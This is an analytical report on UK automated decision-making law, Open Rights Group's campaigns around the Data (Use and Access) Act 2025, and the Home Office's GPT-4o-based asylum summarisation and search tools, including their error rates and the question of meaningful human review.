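Suppose the delivery company asks a manager to approve each account closure. If she approves everything without looking, a court may still find the decisions solely automated, as in the Uber case. If she considers each case properly, neither Article 22 nor its replacement applies, even if software chose the evidence she sees. In 2022 Open Rights Group criticised the government for offering no binding safeguards for such decisions, and in May 2023 it asked Parliament to extend the restriction to "significantly automated" decisions.

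EU law moved partly in that direction in December 2023. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The ruling does not bind UK courts.

The group's 2026 work on asylum claims concerns decisions of this kind. The Home Office uses two tools that run on OpenAI's GPT-4o language model. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses applicants' interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. Asylum Policy Search uses official documents to answer caseworkers' questions about conditions in the applicant's country. The search tool was available to all decision-makers from July 2025 and the summarisation tool from April 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published on 12 October 2026.

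*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) pointed out that both tools write new text instead of retrieving existing passages, so they can leave out relevant facts. For example, an applicant might mention only once, deep in the interview, that police detained him for his politics. If the summary omits this and the caseworker does not read the transcript, the caseworker will decide the claim without knowing a fact that could have changed the result.

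The Home Office tested the tools between May and December 2024, as the Electronic Immigration Network's *Home Office expand AI use asylum decision making after promising pilot results* reported. The department's evaluation estimated that the summaries saved 23 minutes per case and the search tool saved 37 minutes. The department removed 9% of the summaries from the pilot because they were inaccurate or incomplete.

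In March 2026 Open Rights Group published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion it had commissioned from the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. The barristers noted that the rules on automated decisions, which Parliament had rewritten in the Data Act 2025, apply only where no human is meaningfully involved. On the information available, they thought caseworkers were using the tools as an aid and still making the decisions themselves. They therefore considered other law, including the duty to consider all relevant evidence, procedural fairness, the accuracy of personal data and the human rights ban on returning people to torture.

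The barristers' central argument is that it is hard to see how the summaries save time if a caseworker must read the whole transcript to check them. They therefore suspected that caseworkers were relying on the summaries to a material extent. This is a reasonable inference but not proof, since a summary might help a caseworker read the full transcript faster. The barristers also criticised the Home Office for judging the quality of decisions by whether caseworkers with and without the tools reached similar proportions of each outcome. The proportions can be similar even when individual decisions are wrong, because wrong refusals and wrong grants can cancel out.

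The barristers concluded most firmly that failing to tell applicants about the tools and show them the output was likely to be unlawful. Most of their other findings depended on whether safeguards were missing or on how caseworkers used the tools in practice. The headline of Open Rights Group's press release, *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*, is broader than these findings. The barristers accepted that AI could have a lawful place in asylum work with proper safeguards and a human making the final decision. They wrote their opinion for a campaigning client, using public information, and it is not a court ruling.

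In reply to a freedom of information request, the Home Office had said it did not tell applicants because the summary was an additional aid and did not replace the requirement for the decision-maker to review the full transcript. A spokesperson told WIRED in October 2026 that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools "cannot be used in isolation". Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that the department also said it monitored the tools regularly and would publish updated evaluations. These statements answer the charge that software decides asylum claims, but they do not show how carefully caseworkers read the transcripts. The audit trail that the barristers recommended could provide that evidence.

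Later checks raised more doubts about accuracy. Home Office specialists sampled 203 summaries between April and July 2026 and failed 22% at the first assessment, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. They examined 56 at a second stage and failed 30, about 15% of the full sample. Open Rights Group compared both figures with the pilot's 9%, but the two tests may not be equivalent because it was unclear what the specialists counted as a failure.

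The group also objected that the specialists had checked only about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. How they chose the sample matters more than that percentage. A random sample of 203 summaries would be enough to suggest a serious problem, but too small to compare error rates across many nationalities. The search tool had no equivalent quality check, and the minister, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that testing of it had stopped.

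The case also shows how government departments can treat non-binding standards. According to Open Rights Group's *Digital Privacy* page, the Home Office confirmed in answer to a parliamentary question that it had not followed the principles in the government's AI Playbook. It referred to the projects' origins as pilots, although the government had published the Playbook in February 2025, before either tool was fully rolled out. The barristers knew of no regulator that had examined the tools, and cited the white paper's principles in calling for the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration to do so. By late October 2026 the inspector had asked the group for more information while planning the next year's inspections, Bot Mutiny reported, but had not announced an investigation.

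Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit. Restoring the 2023 version of Article 22 would not achieve either, because that version also covered only decisions made solely by automated means. Asylum interviews contain special category data on religion, ethnicity, politics and sexuality, so even the No. 2 bill would have restricted the use of software alone to decide these claims. That restriction does not apply here because a caseworker is involved.

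## What the group asked for and what became law

Open Rights Group's 2022 response mostly criticised the government's plan. In June 2023, the group signed a joint statement that set out an alternative in five demands, which the signatories wanted Parliament to put into law.

### The joint statement's demands

The statement that Public Law Project coordinated had 30 signatories, including Liberty, Big Brother Watch, Child Poverty Action Group, several migrants' organisations, academics, lawyers and the head of policy at the trade union UNISON. They were concerned with public authorities, whereas Open Rights Group's own response had also dealt at length with companies. They wanted:

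- **Mandatory transparency.** Whenever a tool makes or supports a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, the public body would have to tell the person affected, list the tool on a public register, and publish a risk assessment and measures of the tool's impact.
- **Accountability at every stage.** A human would be "meaningfully in the loop" for important decisions. Developers, owners and users of a tool would have clear statutory duties, for example to check it for discrimination.
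- **Public consultation.** The people a new tool would affect, along with academics and civil society, could take part in its design before the government deployed it.
- **A specialist regulator.** An independent and properly funded body would enforce the rules, audit public tools on its own initiative and help people get redress.
- **Bans.** Parliament would prohibit uses of AI that pose an unjustified risk to fundamental rights.

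The signatories' transparency demand was the broadest because, unlike Article 22, it covered tools that only support a decision. Under the proposed rule, a benefits officer who consulted a fraud score but made the decision herself would have had to tell the claimant about the score. The rule would also have covered the Home Office's asylum tools.

The demand for bans was the vaguest. The signatories noted that the EU and the US were beginning to prohibit some uses of AI, but named none that the UK should prohibit. In the press release, Public Law Project's chief executive, Shameem Ahmad, cited South Wales Police's use of facial recognition and the investigation of benefits claimants as "disturbing" examples, but did not say whether Parliament should ban either.

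The signatories called for a specialist regulator, although the government had warned in the white paper that a new regulator would cause confusion. They replied that the existing regulators lacked statutory powers and money. They did not address the government's concern about overlap, because they did not explain how the new body would divide work with the ICO, which already regulates any public tool that uses personal data.

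Most of this went beyond what Open Rights Group had asked for in 2022. It had wanted a statutory footing for existing regulators and binding safeguards for partly automated decisions, which come closest to the accountability demand. It had not called for a new regulator, a compulsory register, consultation before deployment or a set of bans.

The statement went to MPs in the cross-party groups on AI and data analytics, according to the BBC story that Statewatch excerpted. The government told the BBC it was committed to "strong guardrails" for AI but did not address any of the five demands. Its formal February 2024 response to the white paper consultation kept the principles non-statutory.

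### The data bill falls and returns

The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill never became law. Parliament dropped it in the "wash-up", the last few days of sitting before an election, when the parties agree which unfinished bills to pass quickly. Labour won the election in July 2024 and introduced a successor, the Data (Use and Access) Bill, in October.

Open Rights Group's *Briefing* for the House of Lords called the new bill "a step in the right direction". The government had dropped plans to narrow the definition of personal data, let ministers set the regulator's strategic priorities, and abolish the commissioner who oversees biometrics and surveillance cameras. It had also dropped plans to lower the threshold for refusing "vexatious" requests and to require people to approach an organisation before complaining to the regulator. In 2023, the group had objected that these last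 two changes would make automated decisions harder to contest.

The new bill kept the main change to Article 22, now in clause 80. The group asked peers to delete the clause and to extend Article 22 to partly automated decisions, which the ICO had recommended in 2021. It also opposed a clause that would require organisations to make only a "reasonable and proportionate" search for a person's data. The group feared this would reward companies for keeping their records badly or buying AI systems that are hard to search, since they could then hand over less.

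Ministers had defended clause 80 at a roundtable the group attended, saying it would encourage the use of AI, clarify the safeguards and still let people opt out through the general right to object to data processing. The group's best reply was on opting out, because an organisation can override an objection if its own reasons are strong enough. But the group wrongly suggested that individuals must prove that their objections prevail. They have to give reasons based on their situation, and the organisation must then demonstrate compelling grounds for continuing.

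The group was also wrong to say that the clause added no clarity, because the clause defined "solely automated" in statute for the first time. On AI use, the group repeated its 2022 argument about public trust.

In the briefing, Open Rights Group corrected a mistake from *Data Use and Access Bill will fail to protect public*, a press release it issued the day the government published the bill. The group had written that governments and companies "cannot" make significant decisions by automated means. In the briefing it listed the exceptions for consent, contracts and legal authorisation.

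In a joint letter of 6 December, Open Rights Group (2024) and 18 other organisations, including Amnesty International UK and Privacy International, asked Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, to reconsider the changes. Thirty-four individuals, most of them academics, also signed. The signatories accepted that AI had benefits but said it needed public confidence to succeed. They also claimed that students could have used the existing law, but not the bill, to challenge the A-level grades assigned by algorithm in 2020. This claim was too strong, because clause 80, like the 2023 bill, kept the right to contest. Students could still have disputed their grades, though not the use of software to set them.

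The group repeated its objections to clause 80 when the bill reached the Commons in February 2025. In *DUA Bill*, his evidence to the committee examining the bill, delli Santi (2025) concentrated on the regulator instead. He asked MPs to revive two amendments by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, one giving the ICO an explicit duty to investigate infringements and the other limiting how many reprimands it could issue to an organisation before taking stronger action.

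Attempts to strengthen the rules on automated decisions failed. After the bill passed, Open Rights Group reported in *Dangerous Data Bill Affects Us All, Not Just Creative Industries* that the government had rejected additional safeguards, and complained that arguments over AI and the creative industries had dominated the debate. The group was a party to the dispute, but the final text supports its account, because the new rules still cover only decisions that are solely automated.

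### What the Data Act 2025 provides

The bill became law in June 2025 as the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Section 80 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Ministers brought the section fully into force on 5 February 2026 through the Act's Commencement No. 6 regulations.

An organisation can now rely on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using data when it lets software alone make a significant decision. It cannot rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of approved purposes, such as detecting crime, for which it does not have to weigh the effect on the person. Decisions that use special category data remain restricted. They require either explicit consent or a substantial public interest. In the second case, the decision must also be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law.

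The Act keeps the No. 2 bill's safeguards, which are information about the decision, a chance to respond to it, human intervention and a right to contest it. The courier dismissed by software would therefore be in much the same position under the Act as under that bill.

Parliament narrowed one of the powers that critics had attacked in 2023. Ministers can add safeguards, or rule that a particular measure is not good enough, but they cannot amend the article that lists the safeguards. They can still remove decisions from the scope of the safeguards by redefining "meaningful human involvement" or "similarly significant effect". Both Houses must approve such regulations, though the group pointed out that the Commons last rejected a statutory instrument in 1979.

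The rules for the police and intelligence services are looser. A police force can withhold the safeguards if, for example, this is necessary to protect an investigation, but a person must then properly reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as automated only if no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The rule would apparently not apply if an official had that opportunity but never used it.

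For everyone else, much depends on what counts as meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) dated 31 March, sets a fairly demanding test. The reviewer should understand the system's logic and limitations, take the relevant data into account and have the authority to change the outcome. The review must happen for every decision, before the organisation applies it to the person. Spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unreviewed, and designing the system does not count as meaningful involvement either.

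In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning, which counts as meaningful involvement. In another, software predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets her pay for each shift. That decision is solely automated because no one reviews the result.

If the ICO enforced this test, it would address much of the rubber-stamping that the joint statement's signatories had complained about. But the test does not help when software only prepares material for a person who then decides. In a draft impact assessment in May, the ICO (2026) noted evidence that organisations were implementing meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

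The ICO plans to use the guidance in preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The guidance was still unfinished in late 2026. On 13 November, *AdTech 3.0* (2026) described the ICO's guidance on both subjects as "forthcoming".

The ICO's summary of the reform supports Open Rights Group's main charge. The legal blog Inside Privacy quotes the regulator as saying that the Act moved the rules "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", which is the change the group had objected to since 2022.

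### The EU's adequacy decision

The European Commission can declare that a country outside the EU protects personal data adequately, which lets companies send data there without extra legal arrangements. The Commission made two such decisions for the UK in 2021, both with expiry dates.

Open Rights Group warned repeatedly that the new bill put the EU's adequacy decisions for the UK at risk. In one version of the group's briefing for MPs, delli Santi (2025) argued that the bill would open the way to a challenge in the EU's Court of Justice, and that losing adequacy would cost the UK between £1 billion and £1.6 billion. The figure came from a 2020 report by the New Economics Foundation, a think tank, so it doesn't measure how likely the bill was to cause that loss. In June 2025 the group helped to coordinate a letter asking the European Commission to reassess the UK's status. The letter, published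 in Statewatch's *UK undermining data protection rights and putting EU agreements at risk*, cites the weaker limits on automated decisions, ministers' new powers and doubts about the ICO's independence.

The Commission extended the old decisions by six months to examine the amended law. On 19 December 2025 it found UK safeguards "essentially equivalent" to the EU's and renewed both decisions until 27 December 2031, with a review after four years, according to the European Commission's *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow* (2025). The EU's data protection authorities had approved the renewal in October but wanted some points clarified and the Act's implementation monitored, according to the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn.

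The Commission renewed the UK's adequacy status despite the Act, so Open Rights Group's more urgent warnings look overstated. The group's narrower point about the courts is still open, because the Court of Justice can overrule the Commission, as it did when it struck down adequacy decisions for the United States in 2015 and 2020. The renewal is also weak evidence about the UK's rules on automated decisions, because the Commission judged the data protection framework as a whole, and a country can pass that test with a weaker rule in one area.

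### The five demands in December 2026

Transparency has improved, but mostly through policy rather than law. In June 2023 public bodies could choose to publish details of their algorithms under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. In February 2024 the government made these records mandatory for central government departments, but not through an Act, which the signatories had wanted. The Data Act 2025 entitles people to information about solely automated decisions, but it created no equivalent right when software supports an official's decision. *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*, Open Rights Group's press release for a later report, described public-sector AI as opaque and unaccountable. Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green MPs wrote forewords to the report.

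On accountability, the signatories got a statutory definition that requires human involvement to be meaningful, and the ICO's draft test would give it some force. Section 80 puts its duties on the organisation responsible for the decision and does not divide responsibility between the developer, owner and user of a tool.

The Act's new rules on automated decisions do not require government bodies to consult the public before deploying a tool. Data protection law already contained a weaker version of this demand. Organisations assessing a high-risk use of data must seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate", which lets the organisation judge when consultation is worthwhile.

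The UK has no specialist AI regulator, so complaints about automated decisions still go mainly to the ICO. Its record partly supports the signatories' doubts about redress. The June 2025 letter to the Commission cited ICO figures showing that it took regulatory action on one of the 25,582 complaints it received in 2024. The ICO often responds to complaints with measures that have no legal force, so the figure does not mean it ignored the rest. But criticism has continued. In June 2026, Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported that the ICO had been threatened with legal action over thousands of complaints.

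Parliament also did not use the Data Act to ban particular uses of AI by public authorities. The closest provision restricts solely automated decisions that use special category data, but it has exceptions and also applies to companies.

A general AI bill looks unlikely soon. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models, but according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026), ministers were still struggling in October 2026 to agree how far the rules should go. In early December the government said it would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that month that a UK law could cut the country off from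 the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026).

The government has been more willing to legislate on security. On 12 October, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the AI minister, Narayan, announced a team to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents and said he would consider changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Later that month the government proposed a clause that would give it broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026).

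These powers would do little for someone disputing a benefits decision. But Narayan told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks, which is similar to the signatories' argument for independent audits of the government's own tools. Reynolds's objection to a UK law has little force against the joint statement's transparency demand, because requiring councils to register their software and tell people when they use it would give AI companies little reason to withhold their models from Britain.
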